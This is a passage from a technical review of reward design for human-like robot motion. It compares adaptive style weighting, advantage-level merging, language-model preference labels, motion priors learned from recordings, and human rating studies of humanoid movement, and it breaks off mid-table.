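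Wen and colleagues tested ConsMimic on six simulated tasks for which the recorded motions were only partly suitable. A robot arm had to reach a point, but its demonstration followed a wavy path. A four-legged robot had to move forwards in one task and sideways in another, and it learned its style mostly from recordings of forward trotting. A humanoid had to walk on flat ground, stairs and stepping stones, but its recordings came from flat ground. For the arm, the style reward measured how closely the robot followed the recording. For the walking robots, it came from an adversarial motion prior, a network that learns to distinguish recorded from simulated motion.

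The experiments compared ConsMimic with a policy trained on the task alone and with two fixed mixtures, in which style made up a fifth or a half of the total weight. Over five training runs per task, ConsMimic earned nearly as much task reward as the policy trained on the task alone. It also matched the recordings better than any other policy that could do the task. The half-style mixture matched them even more closely but failed on stairs and stepping stones, where the flat-ground recordings were least suitable.

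Wen and colleagues tested only two fixed weights, so a share of 0.3 might have worked as well as ConsMimic on the stairs. ConsMimic's advantage is that it finds a suitable weight for each task during training. The designer still has to choose f, and they used 0.9 for the arm and the humanoid but 0.7 for the four-legged robot. On the arm, lowering f had the intended effect. The robot ignored the wavy demonstration at f = 1, followed it in part at 0.9, and followed it fully at 0.8 while still meeting the minimum.

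They also ran the policy for forward walking on a real ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, at 2 metres per second. The robot used 1,143 ± 450 joules of mechanical energy, 14.5 per cent less than the 1,337 ± 515 joules it used with the policy trained on the task alone. If those ranges are standard deviations over the eight rounds the robot completed, the difference of 194 joules has a standard error of about 240 and could easily be chance, so it would be only weak evidence that natural movement saves energy.

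The same constraint could be used with a human-likeness score learned from preference labels, though Wen and colleagues did not try this. For a robot hand, it would directly limit the loss in task return, whatever the task reward's scale. But neither the constraint nor a small weight would stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

### Merging the signals earlier or later

ConsMimic also differs from a fixed sum by combining advantages instead of rewards. Huang and colleagues tested whether this choice matters for their humanoids with adjustable walking styles. The task reward was for moving in the commanded direction at the commanded speed. Engineers wrote all five style rewards as formulas. The formula for arm swing, for example, uses the speed at which the shoulders rotate. These rewards don't contain the errors of a model learned from labels, but they don't measure whether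 people find the walk natural.

The researchers tried combining the two rewards at three levels. At the *reward* level, they added the weighted rewards and trained one critic on the total, as in Ding and colleagues' method. At the *advantage* level, they gave each reward its own critic and added the weighted advantages before PPO's clipping. At the *loss* level, they clipped each reward's PPO objective separately and then added the results.

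Clipping the task and style advantages separately can change the direction of an update. Suppose an action has become 30 per cent more likely since the last batch, beyond PPO's usual limit of 20 per cent. The action helps the task (advantage +2) but hurts style (advantage −1), and the two have equal weight. If PPO merges the advantages, the total is +1, and clipping sets the gradient for this action to zero. If PPO clips them separately, only the task gradient becomes zero, and the style gradient still lowers the action's probability.

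Huang and colleagues ran the experiment in two independent software systems, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, with three training runs for each method. In ProtoMotions they also tried PCGrad, which removes the part of each objective's update that opposes another's. *Leakage* in the table is the average change in the other four style scores for each unit of weight a user adds to one style. Task return and style scores run from 0 to 1, and a robot earns nothing after a fall.

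| Where the signals merge | ProtoMotions: task return | Leakage | Falls | MimicKit: task return | Leakage | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.761 | 0.285 | 7.4% | 0.870 | 0.402 | 0.34% |
| Advantage | 0.409 | 0.108 | 8.0% | 0.865 | 0.350 | 0.25% |
| Loss | 0.414 | 0.112 | 7.9% | 0.858 | 0.352 | 0.32% |
| PCGrad | 0.393 | 0.114 | 8.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

In ProtoMotions, merging at the reward gave nearly twice the task return of any other method, but also more than twice the leakage. In MimicKit, all methods had almost the same task return, and the gap in leakage was much smaller. Results were similar in a variant of the MimicKit task where the commanded direction kept changing, with task returns between 0.807 and 0.813. The differences in falls between methods in MimicKit are about as large as the variation between training runs. The two systems also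 define a fall differently, so comparing their falls does not show that one produces far steadier robots.

Huang and colleagues suggest that later merging preserves information about each objective, which separates the styles more cleanly but makes the robot less responsive. This can't be the whole explanation. Advantages are linear in the reward, so with perfect critics and no separate rescaling, merging at the reward and merging at the advantage would produce the same update. The difference must come from how accurately the critics learn or from how the software rescales their output. In ProtoMotions, all three methods with separate critics had a task return of about 0.4, regardless of how the signals were handled afterwards. This also suggests that the critics are responsible, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

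Leakage is also an imperfect measure. The style weights always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and some of the change in the other styles is what the user asked for. In ProtoMotions, the merged-reward robots also responded about twice as strongly as the merged-advantage robots to the style the user was adjusting. Their leakage was more than twice as high, but only about a third higher when divided by that response.

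Leakage between styles is irrelevant to a method with a single human-likeness score, and task return matters more. Merging at the reward level gave the highest average task return in all three comparisons, although the lead in MimicKit was tiny. These results therefore give no reason to think that Ding and colleagues' drop in success came from adding the rewards before computing advantages.

### When the learned score also judges the task

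An added score may help the task if the labels behind it take the task into account. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues replaced human raters with the language model GPT-4o mini. They gave it numerical recordings of two attempts and a description of the task and the behaviour they wanted, then asked which attempt was better. They trained a reward model on the answers and added its score to an engineered task reward.

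Jian and colleagues tested this on three tasks from the benchmark that Ding and colleagues used. Compared with PPO on the task reward alone, adding the score raised success from 92 to 99 per cent for handling a kettle, from 91 to 97 per cent for handing over a ball, and from 96 to 99 per cent for turning a cup. The human-likeness term had the opposite effect, and the labels probably explain the difference. Jian and colleagues included the main goals of the task reward in the language model's instructions, so its score gave the policy a second signal about how to succeed.

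The kettle and cup tasks are two of the three that Ding and colleagues discarded. They reported that PPO never learned to handle the kettle well, yet Jian and colleagues' PPO baseline succeeded 92 per cent of the time without a learned score. The teams may have counted success differently, but training settings can evidently matter a lot. With better-trained starting policies, the human-likeness term might have helped on more tasks than Ding and colleagues could test.

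LAPP has no adaptive scale, so Jian and colleagues set the weight of the learned score by hand. They used 1 in every task except a backflip by a four-legged robot, where they used 50 because some parts of the engineered reward were so large. With that weight the robot completed full backflips, while a robot trained with PPO on the engineered reward alone rotated only 49 degrees on average.

A poor learned reward can also reduce task success, even when the robot still receives the engineered task reward. Jian and colleagues trained one version of the reward model on labels from all of training instead of only the most recent attempts, and another with a simpler network that scored one moment at a time. With either version, success on the kettle task improved at first and then fell to about 20 per cent.

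The result about old labels may not carry over to human-likeness. The language model's criteria changed as training progressed, for example from standing up to walking well, so its early labels became misleading. People's idea of a natural hand movement should stay much the same from one round to the next, so it was more reasonable for Ding and colleagues to keep all their labels.

*MAPL* trained a four-legged robot without an engineered reward. It asked a language model separately about how well the robot matched the commanded speed, how stable its body was, and how smoothly it moved. The reward model learned a score for each, and the robot's overall score was a weighted sum of the three. On flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles, the resulting policies tracked speed at least as well as policies trained on an expert's reward. *MAPL* also trained policies on LAPP's single learned score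 without LAPP's engineered reward, and these failed to learn to walk usefully.

Asking the language model about each quality separately seems to make its labels more accurate. On 100 pairs of attempts, its overall judgement with LAPP's prompt agreed with the expert's reward 68 per cent of the time. With separate prompts and repeated queries, its judgements agreed with the matching parts of the expert's reward 88 per cent of the time for speed, 76 per cent for stability and 98 per cent for smoothness. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because ranking attempts by one quality is easier than weighing several at once. But that is also a reason to ask separate questions and let the designer decide how much weight each quality gets.

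Ding and colleagues apply the same principle when they ask people only about human-likeness and leave the task to a formula. The *MAPL* experiments also show how hard it is to separate the questions. Scores for speed and stability produced almost no useful walking, alone or together, while smoothness alone produced some. The language model judging smoothness had instructions always to prefer an attempt without stumbles, so the smoothness score also contained information about whether the robot could walk. All three scores together performed nearly twice as well as the best pair.

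The designers still had to choose the weights for speed, stability and smoothness. They used a ratio of 1.5 to 1 to 0.1 on flat ground and waves, and raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 on stairs and among obstacles, where stumbling is a greater danger. Performance changed little as long as speed and stability had large weights, but it dropped when smoothness had a large weight. These results, from three training runs per setting, are direct evidence that too much weight on movement quality can hurt task performance. They also suggest that the smoothness weight need not be exact as long as it is small.

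### Leaving the trade-off to the labels

*CLIFT* has no separate weight for motion quality, because its raters judged the task and the movement together. The researchers used a real Unitree G1 humanoid controlled by Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model from Google DeepMind. They could send training examples to a service and receive a tuned policy, but they had no access to the model's parameters, so they could not use PPO. Instead, they turned the reward model's scores into labels for the training examples.

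The process first cuts each of the robot's attempts into short sequences of actions and adds up the discounted scores that follow each sequence. It compares each sequence with others that began from similar camera images, and marks the top 30 per cent as good and the rest as bad. The service then trains the policy on all the sequences with these marks. In use, the policy always receives the "good" mark, which steers it towards the better actions. After two rounds of 100 attempts per task, the robot succeeded nearly every time at packing a box, putting a bottle in a carrier and passing a plate from one hand to the other.

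Ranking avoids some of the scale problems described earlier, because doubling every score or adding a constant to all of them leaves the top 30 per cent unchanged. The result still depends on how the reward model scores a clumsy success relative to a graceful failure, and the model learns this from 100 human comparisons, few of which may have involved such a conflict. If users later wanted smoother movement, even if the robot succeeded less often, they would need new labels, whereas Ding and colleagues could just raise α and continue training.

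Preference labels can also set the balance between two rewards that are added together. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, started with a rough reward, such as the distance from a robot's gripper to an object. They then trained a network to supply a correction so that the sum of the two predicted which attempt the labeller preferred. This training sets the size of the correction relative to the rough reward, so nobody has to choose a weight. On five simulated arm tasks, with a program supplying the preferences, the average success rate over training was 78 per cent when the correction was added to the best rough reward and 64 per cent with preferences alone.

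The approach works only if the labels cover everything that matters. If raters judged human-likeness alone, the correction would learn to cancel any part of the task reward that didn't help predict their choices. Cao and colleagues found that their method improved results even when they reversed the sign of the rough reward, so a learned correction can evidently override a reward that favors the wrong behavior. This helps when the engineer has made a mistake, but it would be harmful if the task reward was right and the labels concerned only appearance.

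### How far the results apply to a fixed term

These experiments support adding a small learned term to a task reward, but not using the same weight for every task. Weighting the task and style rewards equally failed for the humanoid on stairs, a backflip needed 50 times the usual weight, and the best weight for smoothness depended on the ground. Ding and colleagues' adaptive scale corrects for the size of the task reward, but not for how much a natural movement interferes with the task. ConsMimic responds to that interference.

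Their results by task suggest that this interference varies. With the human-likeness term, the success rate stayed at 0.85 for doors that open outwards but fell from 0.21 to 0.03 for doors that open inwards. It also fell from 0.82 to 0.61 for picking up and placing an object, but rose from 0.66 to 0.78 for uncapping a pen. Success varied so much between training runs that some of these changes are probably due to chance. But if the same α applied to all 17 tasks, it may have been too large for some and needlessly small for others.

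It is harder to say how the results for walking robots apply to hands. A robot that walks badly often stumbles, so a better gait can improve both its appearance and its performance. For a hand, a human-likeness reward should barely affect task performance after a throw, but during a catch, a small change in finger position may make the hand drop the ball. The best weight could therefore differ between moments of the same task, and neither a fixed weight nor a multiplier based on the average return can adjust for that.

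The experiments used different measures of style as well as different robots. Wen and colleagues measured similarity to recordings, Huang and colleagues used formulas, and Jian and colleagues used a language model that was given numbers but no video. None of these experiments had people rate the same robot's motion at several weights, so it is still unknown how much task success is lost when motion is made more human-like. The robot hands that Ding and colleagues used would suit such a test. Researchers could train the policies with α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, give each the same amount of training, and ask new raters to compare the results.

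## Experiments with motion scores learned from recordings instead of labels

A motion prior can take the place of a reward model trained on labels. The policy still receives a task reward plus a score for how it moves, but the score is learned from recorded movement, so nobody has to compare pairs of videos. The main experiments use whole bodies instead of robot hands and mostly run in simulation, but they still test Ding and colleagues' choices to use one frozen scorer for many tasks and to give it no information about the task.

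### A discriminator that trains alongside the policy

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, trained animated characters in a physics simulator with what they called an adversarial motion prior. The prior is a *discriminator*, a network that receives the character's pose and velocities at two successive moments and learns to distinguish recorded movement from the policy's own. Training pushes its output D towards 1 for recordings and −1 for the policy. The style reward is

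max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

This reward equals 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1, so it is highest when the discriminator classifies the policy's movement as recorded. As the policy improves, the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest motions and learns to detect smaller differences between them and the recordings. This training needs no raters because the source of each motion is already known.

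Peng and colleagues describe the style reward as task-agnostic because the discriminator receives joint rotations, velocities and the positions of the hands and feet, but nothing about the goal. They weighted the style and task rewards at 0.5 each and added them. In one task, a character had to walk up to a target and punch it. Each recording showed either walking or punching, never both, but the policy learned to do one after the other.

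The wrong recordings could also make a policy worse at its task. In another task, the character had to match target speeds of 1 to 5 metres per second. It earned 0.90 of the possible return with a mixture of walking, jogging and running clips, but only 0.46 with walking clips alone, because it kept walking at target speeds that required running. Running is as human as walking, but it differed too much from the walking clips to earn much style reward.

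The discriminator's inputs also mattered. When Peng and colleagues removed the velocities, a character that should have learned to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground, even though a network can in principle compute joint speeds from two successive poses. Ding and colleagues' reward model also has to infer speed from joint angles, but it uses eight steps instead of two.

*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) applied the method to legged robots. It replaced complex hand-written style rewards, and the learned behavior transferred to the real world. The resulting gaits were energy-efficient, which the paper attributes partly to the efficiency of the recorded movements and partly to the policy's ability to switch to the best gait for each speed. This gives some support to the idea that natural movement saves energy, at least in walking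 and running.

### Freezing the discriminator

Peng and colleagues trained a new discriminator for every policy. They thought reusing one should be possible in principle, but warned that a discriminator learns from the motions of a policy doing one task, which could make it less useful for other tasks.

In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy and a discriminator together, froze the discriminator, and used it to train new policies on the same task, which was to reach a location in one of 12 walking styles. A separate classifier recognised the intended style in 96 per cent of the motion when the discriminator trained alongside the policy, but in only 21 per cent when the discriminator was frozen. The frozen discriminator also became less accurate as the new policies trained, which indicates that they were exploiting its errors.

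Cheng and colleagues, whose tennis robot appeared earlier, tried reusing a frozen discriminator from one task in another. The two tasks were running to a goal and following steering commands. They measured naturalness with the *Fréchet distance*, which compares the averages and spreads of motion features in two sets of movements. They scaled it so that two separate sets of recordings are a distance of 1 apart. Policies with their own discriminator had distances of 1.9 and 2.2. Policies with the frozen discriminator from the other task had distances of 316 and 253, worse than the 233 and 193 of policies with no style reward.

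### Frozen models of recorded motion

Mu and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a diffusion model, which they call a score-matching motion prior (SMP). During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded motion, and the network learns to predict the noise. To score a policy, the program adds known noise to the last ten frames of the policy's motion and compares the network's prediction with that noise. The reward is the exponential of minus the average squared error, multiplied by a constant. Predictions are accurate for motions like the recordings and worse for unfamiliar ones. Because the network trains only on recordings and never on a policy's motions, it can stay frozen.

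Heavy noise blurs a stumble until it looks much like a blurred stride, so the network can still predict a sensible correction, but it also hides small faults. Light noise keeps those faults visible, but the network's predictions are then less reliable for motions far from the recordings. Mu and colleagues therefore average the error over three fixed noise levels. When they used one random level instead, characters learning a backflip tended to stand still or fall backwards.

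They then trained a single prior on recordings of running and used it for three tasks. The table gives the share of the possible task return that each policy earned.

| Task | No prior | Discriminator trained with the policy | Frozen discriminator | Frozen SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following steering commands | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Reaching a location | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

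The ball arrived in less than half a second, and the recordings contained no dodging, yet the character learned to jump out of the way. A score for natural movement can therefore help with a task, probably because it steers the policy away from flailing while it searches for a solution. Part of the benefit may come from starting training episodes in poses that the diffusion model generates, which Mu and colleagues found also sped up learning. Ding and colleagues' policies had less to gain from such help because they had already learned their tasks when the human-likeness term was added.

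Training one policy to reach a location took 11.5 hours with this approach, compared with 6.2 hours with a discriminator, although the finished policies run equally fast. Policies trained this way also tend to use only a few of the recorded movements, especially when the dataset is large.

### Rewarding closeness to a corrected motion

Cheng and colleagues' Flow-Matching Motion Prior (FMP), from November 2026, also uses a frozen model of recorded motion, but adds a step. It produces a corrected version of the robot's latest motion and rewards the robot for being close to that version.

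At every control step, the program collects the last ten frames of the robot's motion, which cover 0.2 seconds. Each frame consists of 59 numbers, including the joint angles, the position and velocity of the pelvis, and the positions of the feet and wrists. If x stands for all these numbers and ε for random noise of the same size, the program first blends the two:

x_noisy = (1 − τ)ε + τx

The constant τ sets how much of the original motion survives. In tennis it is 0.4, so the blend is 60 per cent noise. The model then turns the blend back into a clean motion in four steps, moving the numbers each time in a direction that it learned from the recordings. The result, x̂, keeps the general shape of the robot's movement but lies closer to recorded motion. Finally, the program computes the mean squared difference e between x̂ and x, and gives the reward

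exp(−κe/ē)

where ē is the average difference early in training and κ sets how strict the reward is. With κ = 8, as in tennis, a difference as large as the early average earns only 0.0003. A difference one-eighth as large earns 0.37, and one-twentieth as large earns 0.67.

One frozen FMP model was used for both running to a goal and following steering commands, with Fréchet distances of 5.4 and 4.0. A frozen SMP model did about as well. Training a discriminator alongside each policy kept the motion slightly closer to the recordings than reusing a frozen model did.

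Because x̂ is an explicit motion, engineers can inspect it and choose which parts of the body to score. When Cheng and colleagues scored only the legs and feet of a walking robot, the upper body's distance from the recordings rose from 17 to 735, and when they scored only the upper body, the lower body's distance rose from 6 to 112. The robot reached all its goals either way. Leaving a body part out of the score can therefore make it move much less like the recordings. Ding and colleagues' reward model may have this problem, because it leaves out the movement of the hand's base.

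FMP does not simply add its score to the task reward. For walking and running, Cheng and colleagues multiply the task reward by

β + (1 − β) · r_style

and by a further factor for smooth actions. With β = 0.3, the least natural motion still keeps 30 per cent of the task reward. The product keeps style in proportion to the task reward at every step without an adaptive scale, although it works only if the task reward is never negative. It may also explain why the frozen discriminator ruined the robot's movement in Cheng and colleagues' test but not its task performance, whereas Mu and colleagues saw both collapse. Mu and colleagues added the two rewards, so a policy could collect style reward while ignoring the task. In a product, style is worth nothing without task reward.

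For tennis and box carrying, Cheng and colleagues used separate critics and merged the advantages, as ConsMimic does, but they set the weights in advance. In tennis, the style weight was 0.7 times the task weight throughout training. In box carrying, it rose from half the task weight to the same weight during training.

### Tennis as a test of task-agnostic scoring

The tennis experiment compared priors that received information about the ball with priors that did not. A simulated Unitree G1 humanoid had to return balls to a chosen spot, playing a forehand or a backhand as each ball required. The task reward was close to zero except within about 0.1 seconds of contact, so it gave no guidance on footwork or the backswing. The motion data were 500 strokes reconstructed from video, 24 minutes in all.

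One version of the prior received seven extra numbers: where the racket should meet the ball, which way the ball should leave, and how much time remained until contact. The other version learned from the same strokes without these numbers. The policy received the same information about the ball in both cases, so only the prior differed. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a discriminator (AMP) and with SMP, training three policies for each version.

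| Source of the movement score | Information about the ball | Balls struck | Required stroke, cleanly hit | Distance from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% | 2% | 311 |
| AMP | no | 3% | 1% | 9.0 |
| AMP | yes | 59% | 34% | 5.6 |
| SMP | no | 2% | 1% | 37.7 |
| SMP | yes | 80% | 38% | 17.9 |
| FMP | no | 7% | 6% | 32.3 |
| FMP | yes | 81% | 48% | 14.5 |

None of the priors did better than the task reward alone without information about the ball, but the robot learned to hit most balls with all three once that information was included. The policies in the second row moved more like the recorded players than FMP's best policies did, yet they missed 97 per cent of the balls.

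Only two of the three FMP policies with information about the ball learned to play both strokes, while the third played a forehand to almost every ball. Cheng and colleagues explain that x̂ starts from the robot's own motion, so the reward tends to reinforce whichever stroke the robot already plays. Blending in more noise weakens this effect. On a scale from 0 (the robot plays both strokes equally well) to 1 (it plays only one), the average imbalance was 0.24 at τ = 0.2 and 0.73 at τ = 0.8.

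Ding and colleagues' task-agnostic reward model may not fail in the same way. In tennis, the prior had to supply nearly all the guidance before contact. Giving the prior information about the task mattered less where the task reward gave more guidance. For carrying a box, the robot succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts with the task reward alone, 55 per cent with a task-agnostic prior, and 83 per cent with a prior that received the positions of the box and the goal. For running to a goal, a task-agnostic prior was enough. Ding and colleagues' catching tasks are more like carrying a box than playing tennis, because they reward the robot at every step according to the object's distance from its target.

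Giving the scorer information about the task also changes what the score measures. Each recorded stroke is labelled with its moment of contact, so rewarding the robot for resembling the right stroke at the right time also teaches it to hit the ball. The jump in success therefore doesn't show that a scorer needs this information to judge whether a movement looks human. The distances from the recordings also fell, which suggests that it does, but Cheng and colleagues measured them about half a second before contact. A robot that wasn't preparing a stroke at that moment would differ from the recordings however naturally it moved.

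### Learning which recordings fit the moment

FMP needs someone to decide what information the prior should receive and to mark it in the recordings. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the policy's own experience to determine which recordings are relevant. A second network learns to match situations, such as a target far ahead or close behind, with movements that worked better than expected in them. Recordings that suit the current situation then get more weight in training a small add-on that adjusts the prior's output.

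Mo and colleagues tested the method in August 2026 on five simulated tasks, including reaching a location, dodging a ball and dribbling one. Adding it to a discriminator raised the task return by 8 to 64 per cent. Adding it to SMP raised the return by 16 per cent for reaching a location, but by only 2 to 6 per cent for the other four tasks, apparently because a good task-agnostic prior left less room for improvement. The network came to favour long walking clips when the target was near and straight ahead, and fast runs when it was far ahead.

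These gains are in task performance. Mo and colleagues did not evaluate motion quality directly, so it is unclear whether choosing recordings by situation makes a robot's motion look more human. The method also can't supply a movement that the recordings lack.

### A generated reference for walking

In *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a frozen model to predict a walking robot's next pose from its current one. They recorded about 16 minutes of people walking, turning, speeding up and standing still, and adapted the motion to a humanoid robot 1.65 metres tall. The policy earned a task reward for following velocity commands, plus a guidance reward for matching the predicted joint angles and positions of points such as the wrists and ankles.

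Zhang and colleagues call the guidance reward task-agnostic, which overstates its independence from the task. The reward's formula doesn't include the commanded velocity, which is the task, but the predicted pose depends on that velocity, so the command still determines which movement earns the reward. The policy also receives the predicted pose as an input.

| Policy | Distance from recordings (joint angles) | Reward for following velocity commands |
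|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, without the prior | 2.74 | 2.48 |
| Zhang and colleagues, with the prior | 0.93 | 2.45 |
| First earlier controller | 4.09 | 2.50 |
| First earlier controller with a discriminator | 2.71 | 2.31 |
| Second earlier controller | 3.12 | 2.59 |
| Second earlier controller with a discriminator | 2.09 | 2.30 |

The distances are Fréchet distances, on a different scale from Cheng and colleagues'. The generative prior cut the distance by two-thirds and lowered the reward for following commands by about 1 per cent. Adding a discriminator to two earlier controllers improved their movement less and lowered that reward by 8 and 11 per cent. Walking can therefore be made more natural with almost no loss of task reward, but the loss depends on how the score works as well as on the task.

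*RuN* (2025), a later study of humanoid walking, criticises methods like this for still making one policy learn to imitate, keep its balance and follow commands all at once. The small loss in Zhang and colleagues' results suggests that this was manageable for ordinary walking at up to 1.5 metres per second. It might be harder for a hand that has to imitate a person while catching a ball.

### Labels and recordings compared

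A brief search found no experiment that trained the same robot with both a score learned from recordings and one learned from human judgements. *HumanTracker* lists several scores learned from human judgements of motion, but describes them mainly as ways to evaluate or refine generated movement. Any comparison must therefore rely on separate experiments with different robots. None of the motion priors described here was used to control a dexterous hand.

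Learning from recordings can require little data. Ding and colleagues' 4,000 labels took their raters about 11 to 22 hours in total, whereas Mu and colleagues trained a character to follow any speed from 1.2 to 6.8 metres per second using three seconds of recorded walking, jogging and running. But preparing the recordings can take a lot of work. To get 24 minutes of tennis, Cheng and colleagues started with more than 50 hours of video, discarded poor reconstructions, reviewed the rest by hand, and marked the moment of contact in every stroke. They also had to correct the robot's wrist so that the racket faced the right way. For box carrying, they kept only 56 of 312 clips. This work is done once, however, whereas Ding and colleagues' raters had to judge new motions after every round.

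Recordings have to be retargeted to each new robot, and any errors become part of what the prior scores as natural. In Cheng and colleagues' walking data, retargeting left the feet floating a few centimetres above the ground until they corrected it. Some human movements may also be physically impossible for the robot. Raters avoid both problems because they watch the robot and choose between motions it can make. They could presumably do this even for a three-fingered hand, for which there are no human recordings. Recordings are easier to reuse, though. A scorer trained on either recordings or labels takes the joint angles of one particular body as input, so a new robot needs a new scorer. Engineers can retarget the same recordings to train it, but the old labels refer to videos of the old robot.

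The two methods also define human-likeness differently. For a motion prior, it means resemblance to the dataset, whatever that contains. Peng and colleagues trained one prior on a zombie's shuffle, so it scored that shuffle as the ideal way to move. The number of copies of each clip also matters. When Mo and colleagues included each walking clip 100 times, the task return of policies trained with an ordinary discriminator fell by 11.5 per cent, even though the copies added no new information about how people move. With their context-aware discriminator, the fall was only 2.8 per cent.

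With labels, people judge directly what looks human, so a rater can approve of a run even if every earlier video showed walking. But raters can only choose among motions that some policy has produced, which was the obstacle in the cup-swinging task. A discriminator might also penalise small differences from recorded motion that no viewer would notice. The experiments described here don't show how often this happens, because they measured naturalness by comparing motions with recordings or using a style classifier, not by collecting human ratings.

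Both methods can misjudge motions unlike their training data. A reward model trained on labels, like a discriminator, learns from contrasts between examples and doesn't separately measure how unfamiliar a new motion is, so an odd movement can get a high score by accident. The failures of frozen discriminators suggest that training many new policies on one frozen reward model is risky. Ding and colleagues reduced this risk by using motions from many policies and 17 tasks, giving the score a small weight, and collecting new labels between rounds.

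SMP and FMP have more protection because they reward a motion only if it agrees with what the model has learned from recordings. Their corrections still become less reliable as a motion gets stranger. When Cheng and colleagues gave FMP distorted movements, it removed nearly all the jitter, but its corrected versions of falls and exaggerated poses remained further from the recordings. When training the robot to carry boxes, the researchers ended an attempt whenever it moved too far outside the range of the recordings, because the model's corrections were no longer meaningful there.

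## Rating studies: what people judge human-like, and whether models predict it

A human-likeness score is useful as a reward only if people broadly agree about which motions look human and a model can predict their judgements. Ding and colleagues checked both on a small scale. Researchers have since collected far more judgements of humanoid robots and animated people, but they have collected few of hands.

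### Disagreement among five raters

Ding and colleagues wanted their reward model to match the raters' preferences and to clearly favour some of the existing policies over others. The model met the first requirement on two example tasks, where its average scores broadly agreed with the raters' choices. They add that a task like cup swinging may not show this agreement and give that as a reason for discarding it, so results on the tasks they kept may overstate how well the model matches the raters' preferences.

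They also broke down the preferences by rater for two tasks, operating a switch and catching two objects. Most individual scores were in the same direction as the group's, but raters sometimes disagreed about a set of policies. It's hard to tell how serious the disagreement was, because each rater saw a different random selection of pairs. If five people share 1,000 comparisons across 17 tasks, each person judges about 12 pairs per task, and each of the ten sets comes up only two or three times. With so few pairs, two people with identical taste could easily produce opposite scores. Measuring agreement properly requires several people to judge the same pair, which Ding and colleagues do not report doing.

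These tasks may also have been unusually hard to judge. The final policies never succeeded with the switch and caught both objects only about 5 per cent of the time. If many videos showed failures even though they were filtered for success, some raters may have judged the failure while others looked only at the fingers.

### Scores that became more neutral

The reward model's scores for different sets of policies moved closer to neutral between the first and third rounds on the eight tasks that Ding and colleagues examined. They interpret this as "a more delicate preference" for human-like behaviour. That seems to conflict with their second requirement, since a model with neutral scores no longer clearly favours any policy.

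A more encouraging explanation is that the policies had become more alike. They were all trained on the same human-likeness term, so the worst may have become about as human-like as the best. The model's similar scores would then be accurate.

The labels could also have produced the change without any improvement in the motion. If raters choose one kind of motion over another 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting difference in score under the Bradley-Terry formula is about 1.4. If they choose it 60 per cent of the time, the difference is only 0.4. A model trained on 1,000 answers may partly memorise them and assign large differences, which should shrink as more answers accumulate, some of them contradictory. The differences would then reflect more accurately how little the raters agreed, but the model would not necessarily rank motions better.

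Ding and colleagues changed both the model and the recordings in each round, so their results can't separate these explanations. Scoring one fixed set of recordings with every round's model would help. If those scores also became more neutral, the model had changed, but if only the scores for each round's new recordings did, the policies had changed.

The cause matters because neutral scores weaken the human-likeness term. This does no harm if the policies already produce good motion, but if the model's predictions have just become less certain, further training will do little to correct motions that people still find odd.

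### Rating motion without the robot's appearance

In a much larger study, *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate whole-body motion in 500 five-second clips of humanoid robots and 500 of people, covering 15 kinds of action. The robot clips showed 11 robot models, and many of the clips were filmed at robotics events in 2025. The researchers transferred the motion in every clip to the same untextured human figure so that raters couldn't recognise a robot by its metal shell.

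Thirty people rated all 1,000 clips on a scale from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from human), which took each person almost 17 hours. The researchers then removed five raters who were in the worst quarter both for squared distance from the average score and for how well their ranking of the clips matched the average ranking. Removing people who disagree with the average automatically raises agreement, so the remaining 25 probably look more consistent than a new panel would.

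| Action | People | Real humanoids | Simulated humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | not given |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Kicking a ball | 3.93 | 1.79 | 2.70 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.41 |
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |

Real humanoid robots scored 1.31 points below people for walking and 3.23 points below for jumping. Li and colleagues suggest that robots still struggle with fast movements that require coordination and balance. Some robots may score much higher than average. In a separate test, motions from XPeng's IRON, a humanoid released in November 2025, averaged 4.36, above the average for people walking in the main study.

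The ratings of the simulated clips suggest a limit to motion priors: a policy that perfectly matched retargeted human recordings might still look robotic. The clips came from a dataset of such recordings, so the humanoid was reproducing movements that people had made. Raters still scored them well below the human clips, by about 1 point for dancing and 2.5 for jumping. However, part of the gap may come from converting the videos. The conversion software was designed for people, and according to the supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test*, fitting a robot's motion to a human body introduces errors.

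Scores for real people also varied by action, from 3.13 for skiing to 4.43 for jumping. This 1.3-point difference is about the same as the gap between people and robots for walking. A single scorer trained on such ratings would partly reward the choice of action. Ding and colleagues avoid this in their labels by always comparing two videos of the same task.

Despite its name, the test measured how closely a motion fits people's idea of human movement, not how often a robot fooled raters, since it did not ask them whether each clip showed a person or a robot. A real person's motion can fail to fit that idea. When volunteers deliberately imitated robots, the ratings of their motions partly overlapped with those of the robots, and some matched pairs of dance clips scored almost the same.

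### Predicting the ratings

Li and colleagues trained a network, PTR-Net, to predict a clip's average rating from a sequence of body poses. They used 80 per cent of the clips for training and the rest for testing. They compared PTR-Net with two general-purpose models that can interpret video, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the model put the clips in the same order as the raters, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

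| Model | Average error, in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PTR-Net | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| MotionBERT, an existing motion model, trained further on the ratings | 0.63 | 0.61 |
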